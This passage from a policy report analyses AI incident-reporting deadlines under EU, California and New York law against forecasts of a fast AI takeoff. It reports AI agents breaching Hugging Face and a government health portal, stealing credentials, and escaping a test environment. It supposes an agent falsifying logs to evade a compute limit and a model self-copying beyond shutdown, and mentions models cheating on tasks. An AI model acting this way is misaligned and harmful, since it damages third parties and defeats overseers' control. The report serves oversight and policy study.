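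If the test had used only the prototype, the agents could have done nearly all the same damage, and OpenAI would have had a much better argument that the Act did not apply. The AI Office's right to a report would then have depended on which models the company happened to test together.

OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against hacking for the test, so it could still have argued that the duty did not apply because customers had never had access to the version that attacked Hugging Face. That argument is fairly weak, since the Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same model even after further training, and a change in safeguards is usually a smaller change.

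Whether a breach like this one must be reported could also depend on how much harm it causes. The agents copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's live systems, so they arguably caused serious harm to property. If Hugging Face had stopped them before they took anything, the event might have been only a near miss, for which the Code of Practice requires no separate report.

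By October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the dispute had become the first test of the EU's enforcement powers over AI developers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that the AI Office had requested information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The requests, which followed the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three breaches, suggest that the Commission believes the Act gives it authority over at least some of what happened in these tests. Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

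The requests may not settle whether the Act covers a model that its developer never releases. If both companies supply the information without challenging the AI Office's authority, no court will have to decide the question. It would then stay open until a company refused, perhaps in a more urgent case.

OpenAI filed an incident report about the German wiki, but neither the company nor the Commission has said which duty the report was meant to fulfil or whether the agents ran on released models. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems", but that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

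OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, so its deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach is five days after it becomes aware that its model was involved. Counting from 20 July, it easily met that deadline for the attack on Hugging Face. But responders had already found on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service. If that had qualified as a serious breach, the report would have been due on 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. It probably didn't qualify, because the agents had harmed nobody outside the company and OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

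### Incidents that nobody disclosed

All of these delays come from incidents that somebody made public. Hugging Face announced its own breach, outside researchers found the messages on the German wiki, and the developers disclosed most of the others. An incident that harmed nobody outside the company, or whose victim never noticed, would not become public unless the developer disclosed it.

KQED warned in July that Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers might have had similar incidents without disclosing them. Meta disclosed some within weeks, and in September Google confirmed incidents that had happened before KQED's warning.

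The count also leaves out the longest delays, because it includes only incidents that someone has discovered. If an agent got into an outside system on 18 June, a list of known incidents on 15 October would include the case only if someone had found and disclosed it within 119 days. If the developer took a year to do so, the case would be missing from the 2026 figures, and the average delay would look shorter than it is.

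There is also a bias in the opposite direction, toward long detection lags, because developers probably catch and stop many minor incidents within minutes and never publish them. KQED mentions one that OpenAI did publish, on 20 July, in which the company had paused an unreleased model after it got out of its test environment and posted on GitHub, a code-sharing website. If most incidents are stopped quickly and never published, the typical detection lag is much shorter than the cases in the table suggest. Those cases would then represent failures of monitoring, which matter most for a reporting law but are weak evidence of ordinary practice.

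Governments may also know more than the public does. Reports to Cal OES are confidential, and the Commission knew of at least two incidents before their developers announced them. But at the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If the legislator responsible for overseeing the law could not tell, the absence of public reports is very weak evidence of how many incidents there have been.

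## How long would a fast takeoff last?

Published estimates run from about a month to several years, and one group of economists calculates that AI doesn't yet speed up its own development enough to start a takeoff. The estimates also cover different periods. Some begin when AI can do all AI research, others when it already outperforms the best human researchers. Some end at superintelligence, others when research reaches a certain speed. Estimates of nine and eighteen months can therefore describe much the same course of events.

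### The AI 2027 scenario and its forecast

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses each generation of AI to build the next. According to a summary posted under the same title, the main milestones fall within months of each other in 2027. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* quotes the story's description of November 2027, when 400,000 copies of a system named Agent-5 work together. In AI research, each copy is twice as far ahead of the best human genius as that genius is ahead of a typical scientist at a leading laboratory.

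The numbers behind the story come from AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next if they had no help from AI and could improve only software. It also estimates a research speed multiplier, the number of days of ordinary progress that AI-assisted research achieves in one day.

| Milestone | Forecast date (range) | Date in the story | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone (80% interval) | Research speed multiplier |
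|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence, much better than the best human at every cognitive task | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 | — | 2,000 |

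Superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman AI researcher in the forecast and four months after it in the story. The multipliers explain how 114 years of human work could fit into so little time. The first stage, 19 years of work, would take about nine months at 25 times the ordinary speed and less than one month at 250 times. The multiplier rises during this stage, so the story's three months are plausible on these assumptions. The last stage, the remaining 95 years of work, would take 4.6 months at a multiplier of 250 and about two and a half weeks at 2,000, and the story allows one month for it.

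Nine months is only the central case, and it depends heavily on the multipliers. If a superhuman AI researcher sped up research by 5 times instead of 25, and the multiplier stayed there, the first 19 years of work would take almost four years. The human-only times are even less certain. The forecasters' interval for the last stage runs from 2.4 years to a million years, so they have very little idea how hard it would be. Their range for when superintelligence arrives runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

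The takeoff would be longer if measured from an earlier milestone in the story, the superhuman coder. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* defines this as an AI that can do any coding task that the leading company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The forecast of when it would arrive assumes that neither governments nor companies slow AI development. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in 2026, so that assumption has already failed at least briefly.

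The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), which covers both the start and the speed of a takeoff, predicts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. A large part of the change comes from the forecasters now expecting AI to speed up research less before it can do all the coding. This delays the takeoff without necessarily making it longer, but it weakens the idea that progress would already be fast when the takeoff began.

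### When feedback speeds up progress

AI 2027 assigns a multiplier to each milestone. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine what would make progress keep accelerating. They consider AI that can do all of AI development by itself, from choosing research questions to testing the finished system. Sceptics often object that such AI could not build better chips fast enough to cause explosive progress. Eth and Davidson answer that better software might be enough.

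Their feedback loop works like this:

1. A company runs a workforce of AI researchers on a fixed number of chips.
2. The AI researchers find improvements that double what the software can do with those chips.
3. The company can now run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.
4. The larger workforce looks for the next doubling, which is harder to find because the easiest improvements are gone.

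The larger workforce speeds up the search, while the shortage of easy ideas slows it down. A number called *r*, the returns to software research, shows which effect is stronger. It is the number of times software capability doubles when total research effort to date doubles:

software capability = (total research effort so far)^*r*

If *r* is above 1, each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of software capability, so progress accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. In this simple model, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months:

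| Returns (*r*) | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total time for a 16-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 90 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months | 15 months |

If *r* stayed at 2, all the later doublings together would take only about five more months, and the formula would then give infinite capability. That can't happen, because there is a limit to what any given set of chips can do. A real explosion would slow down as software approached that limit, so the length of a takeoff depends partly on how far away the limit is.

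Research usually has diminishing returns. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research. Better wheat did not produce more plant scientists, but a better AI model can increase the number of AI researchers, which is why Eth and Davidson think feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

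Automation alone doesn't guarantee the explosion that Good predicted, though. In Cunningham and colleagues' models, the explosion may not happen if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if research runs short of something that AI can't supply.

### How much progress could fit into a year

Eth and Davidson asked whether a software intelligence explosion would happen, and Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated its size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Davidson and Houlden's model has four main inputs: how much software progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, the value of *r*, how far software is from its limits, and how much each additional researcher adds when many work in parallel.

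Davidson and Houlden guess that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. A year of AI progress here means a year of total progress at recent rates, from better software and more computing power combined. In their model, this progress comes from software alone, so it would be faster if companies kept adding chips.

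Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a million-fold improvement in software might mean. A company that started with 30,000 AI researchers as good as top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, could end up with 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden call their own model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and have little confidence in its specific numbers.

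Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed the more recent paper by Chan and colleagues in a personal capacity. Chan and colleagues consider an intelligence explosion that would compress years of advances "into months or less", and they cite more specific modelling. According to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), some models project that AI progress would be ten times as fast a year and a half after full automation. At that speed, a year of today's progress would take about five weeks. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports that the estimate rests on historical data and assumes that nothing blocks the process.

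This figure is a speed, while Davidson and Houlden's is an amount of progress, but a calculation can connect them. Suppose research runs at its ordinary pace on the day AI takes over, and its speed then rises by the same percentage every month until it reaches ten times that pace after 18 months. Those 18 months would contain about six years' worth of progress, with about five of them in the final year. That is between Davidson and Houlden's three-year and ten-year marks, so the two estimates are broadly compatible.

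The reason to expect such a large speed-up is that AI could greatly expand the research workforce. Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced models. According to Stan's summary of the paper, once AI reached expert level, one company's existing computing power could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Those researchers would still share the same chips for their experiments.

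Chan and colleagues list several things that could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), which relies on Axios, mentions limits on hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns. Exame adds that models still disobey instructions and cheat on tasks, and that training a large model takes three months or more. If every generation required a full training run and the runs could not overlap, a nine-month takeoff would allow at most three generations. A company could partly avoid this limit by training a finished model further.

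### What researchers have measured so far

The most widely used measure of AI progress is the length of tasks AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), a summary of an analysis by Anthropic, reports that this length has been doubling every four months, down from every seven months a year earlier. Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours in 2026.

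Tasks become about 3.3 times as long in a year with a doubling time of seven months, and eight times as long with a doubling time of four months, so the change from seven months to four is a real acceleration. But if the doubling time stayed at four months, progress on this measure would be fast and steady, without the further acceleration that an *r* above 1 would produce. Task length also differs from research output, so *r* can't be calculated from it.

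The share of research that AI does is more relevant here. Anthropic's figure for this share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August 2026. Chan and colleagues note OpenAI's September report that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. They also cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

If AI did 26% of the research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the research would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90% of the work. The actual speed-up could be larger than this calculation suggests, because AI can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. It could also be smaller, because the tasks that AI takes over first may matter least. Both the 26% figure and OpenAI's statement come from the companies themselves.

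Reports of how much AI helps researchers also vary. Cunningham and colleagues collected several:

- Technical workers who answered a survey by METR estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
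- In April 2026 Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

Self-reports are weak evidence, and an earlier METR study of experienced open-source programmers found that AI tools slowed them down. *RSI Is the New AGI* links the rise in code output to Anthropic's release of its coding agent, Claude Code.

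One experiment tested more directly whether AI can find improvements in AI training. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR then let six AI models work on the same problem with up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. The models started from code that people had already improved 78 times, so few easy gains remained. A takeoff would also require AI researchers to find gains when few easy ones remain.

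Observers disagree about what the measurements mean taken together. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes two readings of AI's role in research, as the early stages of a self-improvement loop or as an ordinary tool comparable to a modern programming language. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks an acceleration may have begun but that it is too early to tell, because Mythos is a single data point and may owe its abilities to an unusually large increase in training compute. He also thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to explain an acceleration.

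### Whether the feedback loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues turned some of these measurements into a rough test. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems alone can keep speeding up progress, without more human researchers or more computing power for training. Their test multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

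Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a company needs to train a model of a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research, which plays the same role as *r*, to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

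For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to roughly double the research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive over those 16 points, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. A doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort by slightly less than half, and the loop would weaken with each round.

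Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration. This conclusion has some margin for error, because the fourfold gain is probably too high and people's labour is only one input to research. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and they think the gain per point has been rising, so the current figure may be higher.

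The 15% threshold is also less firm than it looks, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates. If one changes only that number in their calculation, the threshold moves a lot:

| Estimated growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times a year (small models) | 42% |
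| 2.5 times a year (models at the frontier) | 18% |
| 3 times a year (the figure they use) | 15% |
| 3.5 times a year (all stages of training) | 13% |
| 10 times a year (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold would fall below 9%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But research effort may also have grown more than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The test is useful for organising the evidence, but the data are too poor for it to settle the question.

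In a note for their employer, METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists who worked on the paper, describe its calibration as a first draft. They find many reasons an acceleration might fizzle out but no overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they cannot rule out a rapid acceleration that lasts. They also want AI companies to publish more data, such as how the companies divide research spending between people and computing power.

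### What could slow a takeoff down

The chips that companies use for experiments may be the most important limit, because researchers have to test their ideas. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand but the company had no more chips, most of the researchers would spend their time waiting for results.

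How much the need for experiments would slow a takeoff depends on whether good thinking can replace them. An AI workforce might choose its experiments more carefully, or test ideas on smaller models. Eth and Davidson accept that bottlenecks would slow progress but think there may be ways around them. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to measure how well research labour can replace experimental computing power produced inconclusive results.

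Another problem with testing on smaller models is that past algorithmic improvements helped large models more than small ones. An appendix to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues considers an extreme case where better algorithms help only as long as the company has the computing power to use them. Without new chips, capabilities would eventually stop rising, however good the researchers were. But researchers may have found improvements that favour large models only because companies kept building larger ones. If chips became the limit, researchers would have a reason to look for other kinds.

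AI may also improve some parts of the process much more than others, which could produce a brief spurt instead of a long acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each cost $50 million. If AI made one step ten times cheaper, the total would fall from $100 million to $55 million. Even if that step became free, training would still cost $50 million, half the original total, until AI improved the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts like this, with AI helping most where researchers can easily check results.

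Computing power might also grow more slowly than it has. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Slower growth in computing power would matter if better software needed more chips to be useful, but it would not stop a purely software-driven explosion.

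A lack of data could also slow a takeoff. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* examines this possibility as a challenge to the view that a fully automated research cycle would take AI from human level to what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in under a year. According to Transformer, both AI 2027 and an earlier essay, *Situational Awareness*, rest on this view. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* makes a similar objection in more detail. It argues that most skills require practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most kinds of work. In most cases the data doesn't exist, so learning more efficiently from existing data wouldn't solve the problem. AI would have to collect it slowly and expensively by working in the real world.

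This objection applies mainly to the end of a takeoff. AI systems can practise AI research inside the company, where experiments produce quick feedback, but they can't practise surgery or diplomacy there. The objection therefore does little to weaken AI 2027's step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, but it seriously challenges the claim that superintelligence in every field would follow a few months later.

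Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Software, mathematics and games could advance quickly while messier fields moved slowly. They add that this could change if AI researchers discover algorithms that learn from very few examples while in use. Such algorithms would reduce the need for practice and could turn narrow progress into broad progress fairly quickly.

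### The case for a gradual and visible rise

If AI has to learn by working in the real world, customers would notice what it could do at each stage, and officials would have time to learn from the failures of weaker systems. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* says that models will improve faster as AI takes over more of the work of improving them, but that their effects on society depend on deployment and adoption. It suggests that many of the barriers to those effects will be harder for better AI to overcome than people assume.

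Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that sudden jumps in test scores and rapid drops in cost don't mean that general intelligence is soaring. When a new benchmark comes within reach of current techniques, companies train hard for it, and scores shoot up. Costs for particular tasks fall just as quickly because companies focus on those tasks and training becomes more efficient.

These arguments are stronger for the world outside AI companies than inside them. A company could automate most of its research long before hospitals or factories changed much, and outsiders might conclude from the slow adoption that AI progress was slow too. If a takeoff stayed inside a company for its first six months, it would look gradual from outside until the company released its models.

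Forecasters disagree about whether a sharp acceleration will come soon. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. Both forecasts were made before AI-led research grew in 2026. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about when a takeoff might start, and one that starts late could still be short.

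Over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research. IFP, a US think tank, assessed the letter and found empirical evidence of rapid progress towards fully automating AI research, but a much weaker understanding of how much this would accelerate AI progress.

### The estimates side by side

The table lists estimates roughly from shortest to longest, followed by views that give no length. According to the Future of Life Institute, the table's 2023 survey asked machine learning researchers about technological progress in general, so it covers more than AI.

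| Length | Who holds it | Start | End | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 month | AI 2027, the story's last stage | Superintelligent AI researcher | Superintelligence in every field | One storyline |
| 4 months | AI 2027, the story | Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligence in every field | One storyline |
| Months or less | Chan and colleagues | Automation of AI research | Years of ordinary progress completed | Possible, on preliminary evidence |
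| 9 months | AI 2027, the forecast | Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligence in every field | End date from June 2027 to after 2100 |
| Under 1 year | *Situational Awareness* and AI 2027, as Transformer describes them | Human-level AI | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | — |
| Under 1 year | Davidson and Houlden | Full automation of AI research | More than 3 years of progress completed | About 60%; about 20% for more than 10 years |
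| About 1.5 years | Models that Chan and colleagues cite | Full automation of AI research | AI progress ten times as fast | Assumes nothing blocks the process |
| Under 5 years | 53% of researchers in the 2023 survey, who thought it at least 50% likely | AI automates most research and development | Technological progress more than ten times as fast | Respondents gave probabilities |
| No figure, but not rapid | *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* | Full automation of AI research | Superintelligence in every field | Depends on real-world deployment |
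| Not yet under way | Cunningham and colleagues | AI systems of mid-2026 | Self-sustaining acceleration | Very rough calibration; feedback appears to be strengthening |

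## How far could AI advance before a report is due?

Fifteen days is much shorter than most published estimates of how long a takeoff would take, but if AI made research ten times faster, that period would bring five months' worth of progress at the ordinary speed. Unless a source is named, the numbers below were calculated for this report from assumed inputs.

### The window as a share of the takeoff

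A first comparison is the reporting window as a share of the takeoff's length. A 15-day window is about 4% of a one-year takeoff. The last column uses 120 days, roughly the longest New York could wait for a quarterly summary filed on time.

| Length of takeoff | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.3% | 0.8% | 4% | 33% |
| 3 months | 1% | 3% | 16% | 130% |
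| 1 month | 3% | 10% | 50% | 400% |
| 1 week | 14% | 43% | 214% | 1,714% |

A figure above 100% means the takeoff ends before the report is due. A 72-hour window stays below 100% in every row, though it takes up nearly half of a one-week takeoff. The 12-day difference between California's window and New York's is about 3% of a one-year takeoff, so the choice between them matters little in that case, but it is 40% of a one-month takeoff.

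These shares are based on a constant pace of research, but research would speed up during a takeoff. Suppose a takeoff lasts 90 days and the speed of research doubles every 30 days, from 10 to 80 times its ordinary speed. The first 15 days would contain 6% of the total progress and the last 15 days 33%. A 15-day reporting window would therefore span over five times as much progress at the end of the takeoff as at the beginning.

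### Progress during the delay

If the research speed multiplier, *m*, stays constant, a delay of *D* days contains this many days of ordinary progress:

progress = *m* × *D*

If the multiplier itself doubles every *k* days, adding up the progress from each moment of the delay gives:

progress = (*m* × *k* ÷ ln 2) × (2^(*D*/*k*) − 1)

The natural logarithm of 2, ln 2, is about 0.693. With *m* = 10 and *k* = 30, the first bracket is 10 × 30 ÷ 0.693, or 432.8. For a 15-day delay, the second bracket is 2^0.5 − 1, or 0.414, and the product is 179 days. For a 120-day delay, the second bracket is 2^4 − 1, or 15, and the product is 6,492 days.

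| Delay | Multiplier stays at 10 | Multiplier starts at 10 and doubles every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 10 days | 10 days |
| 72 hours | 30 days | 31 days |
| 15 days | 150 days | 179 days |
| 120 days | 3.3 years | 17.8 years |

Acceleration barely changes the results for the two short windows, since the multiplier has little time to grow. It changes the result for the quarterly summary far more, because the multiplier doubles four times before the summary arrives.

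Neither input describes AI research today. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published estimates of how much AI multiplies coding speed at the leading companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, put the multiplier at about 2, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. If all research sped up like that, a 15-day delay would contain about 30 days of unaided progress and a 120-day delay about 280. The multiplier would take about 16 months to grow from 2 to 10, and each further doubling would take more than five months. A 30-day doubling time would therefore be a sharp break from the current trend, though the forecasters expect the trend to steepen somewhat. The starting figure is also uncertain, since Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value.

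The formula also assumes that every doubling takes equally long. In the original model behind AI 2027, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first took 30 days, the next would take 21 and the one after that about 15. All the doublings together would take 30 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or 100 days. The multiplier would then be infinite before a 120-day delay ended, so something would have to slow the process first.

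In the median case of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if the only driver were AI's improving judgement about which experiments to run. A 120-day delay would then allow 13.4 years of progress instead of 17.8. But the doublings get faster in 38% of the model's simulations, so the figures for the quarterly summary are very uncertain. The 15-day figure hardly depends on the pattern because the first doubling isn't complete by then.

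### The multipliers in AI 2027

AI 2027's takeoff forecast gives multipliers for four milestones, and its story gives a date for each. The multipliers and dates together imply a doubling time for each stage. Between August and November 2027, for example, the multiplier rises from 25 to 250, which is 3.3 doublings in 92 days, or one every 28 days.

| Milestone in the story | Multiplier | Doubling time until the next milestone | Progress in 24 hours | Progress in 72 hours | Progress in 15 days |
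|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, March 2027 | 5 | 66 days | 5 days | 15 days | 81 days |
| Superhuman AI researcher, August 2027 | 25 | 28 days | 25 days | 78 days | 1.2 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, November 2027 | 250 | 10 days | 259 days | 2.3 years | 18 years |
| Artificial superintelligence, December 2027 | 2,000 | None given, so held constant | 5.5 years | 16 years | 82 years |

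In the first stage, research advances by less than three months even over California's 15-day reporting window. By November, it advances by more than eight months in the 24 hours allowed under the shortest deadline. Quarterly summaries are too slow by then. New York's summary for October to December 2027 would be due on 30 January 2028, after superintelligence had arrived in the scenario.

The largest figures in the table, such as "eighty-two years of progress", should be read as little more than "a great deal of progress". AI 2027 notes that advanced AI would eventually make discoveries that people would never make unaided, so comparing its speed with theirs stops making sense.

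The smaller figures also depend on guesses. AI 2027 estimated the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher in three ways. Multiplying a list of separate speed-ups gave 417, which it rejected as too high. Two methods based on small surveys gave 26 and 24, so it settled on 25. The survey behind the estimate of 24 had five respondents. The estimate of 26 has a 90% interval of 8 to 139. With a constant multiplier, a 15-day delay would contain four months of progress at the low end of that interval and 5.7 years at the high end.

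The multiplier of 26 already includes some of the bottlenecks. The forecasters reasoned that researchers working 30 times as fast would have only a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of their own time, and estimated that this would cut their gain from 30 times to about 7. They then added the effects of more copies and greater skill, and subtracted something for the copies' shared blind spots, to reach 26.

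Others object that the steps AI can't speed up would limit overall progress. If a tenth of the work couldn't be sped up at all, 15 days could never produce more than 150 days of progress. AI 2027 partly accepts this but argues that an AI with better judgement would run more valuable experiments, so each slow step would yield more. That argument is reasonable for choosing experiments, but less so for steps that take a fixed time however good the idea is.

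Training is one such step. A company has to train a model before it benefits from most software improvements. The AI Futures Project changed its takeoff model in August 2026 to account for this, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts. Some of the 1.2 years of progress in the table could therefore be ideas that no working model used yet. The delay would then be less dangerous than if working models already used all of that progress, though the government would have less time to act once the company finished training.

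The multipliers also measure only software progress. AI 2027 attributes about half of recent AI progress to computing power for training, so a comparison with overall progress requires roughly halving them. A 15-day delay in August 2027 would then allow about seven months of overall progress.

### Adding the time before discovery

All these calculations count the delay from when the company discovers an event. California's law does the same, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. A summary of the bill by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee instead puts the deadline at 15 days from "the incident", which would include the time taken to detect it.

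The Medicare case shows the difference between counting a deadline from the incident and counting it from discovery. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, so detection took at most 54 days. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, not through a live alarm. A 15-day deadline counted from the incident would have passed on 4 July, 39 days before 12 August, the latest possible date of discovery.

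OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 29 days after the 12 August record. The agency checked the mailbox once a day, and its staff saw the message almost 36 hours after it was sent. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after the email. Australia is also investigating why the government's systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

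The table compares what happened with two hypothetical laws that would have required OpenAI to notify the agency within 15 days or 72 hours of discovery. It assumes that OpenAI used the whole window and the government took the same nine days. The last two rows show how far AI could advance during the total delay in a takeoff.

| | As it happened | 15-day window | 72-hour window |
|---|---|---|---|
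| Detection lag | 54 days | 54 days | 54 days |
| Discovery to notice | 29 days | 15 days | 3 days |
| Notice to the prime minister's office | 9 days | 9 days | 9 days |
| Total delay | 92 days | 78 days | 66 days |
| Progress if the multiplier stays at 10 | 2.5 years | 2.1 years | 1.8 years |
| Progress if it starts at 10 and doubles every 30 days | 8.7 years | 6.0 years | 4.3 years |

Cutting the reporting window from 15 days to 72 hours saves 12 days, while the detection lag is 54 days, 4.5 times as long. If OpenAI had discovered the breach on the day it happened, the prime minister's office would have known within 24 days even under a 15-day window. With an accelerating multiplier, AI would make about 320 days of progress in that time, compared with 4.3 years under a 72-hour window with the real detection lag.

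The shorter window still helps when detection is slow. With an accelerating multiplier, the 12 days it saves come late, when research is fastest, and amount to about 1.7 years of progress. Detection can also take less time than reporting. OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack nine days after the attack began, less than the 12 days between the two windows. If it had then used all of a 15-day window, most of the delay would have come after discovery.

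### An early trigger and a late one

A reporting window limits the delay only if a reportable event happens, and the date of the first event can matter more than the length of the window. In a hypothetical 120-day takeoff where the multiplier starts at 10 and doubles every 30 days, reaching 160 by the end, AI would make 17.8 years of ordinary progress.

In the early-trigger case, an AI agent falsifies a usage log on day 10 to get around its developer's limit on computing power. The developer discovers this on day 12 and accepts that it meets the deception clause in the state laws, although a real company might dispute that. The report would be due on day 15 with a 72-hour window and on day 27 with a 15-day window.

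In the late-trigger case, a model copies itself to outside computers on day 40 and the developer can't shut the copy down. The copy harms nobody until day 100, when it disrupts a hospital's systems and injures a patient. The developer discovers the injury and its cause the same day. Because the case involves no deception, the state laws don't require a report during the 60 days between the copying and the injury.

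The table also includes the early trigger with the 54-day detection lag from the Medicare case. Each percentage is the share of the takeoff's total progress made since day 0.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Report due, 72-hour window | Progress by then | Report due, 15-day window | Progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early trigger, quick detection | Day 10 | Day 12 | Day 15 | 179 days (3%) | Day 27 | 375 days (6%) |
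| Early trigger, slow detection | Day 10 | Day 64 | Day 67 | 4.4 years (25%) | Day 79 | 6.2 years (35%) |
| Late trigger, same-day detection | Day 100 | Day 100 | Day 103 | 11.6 years (65%) | Day 115 | 15.7 years (88%) |

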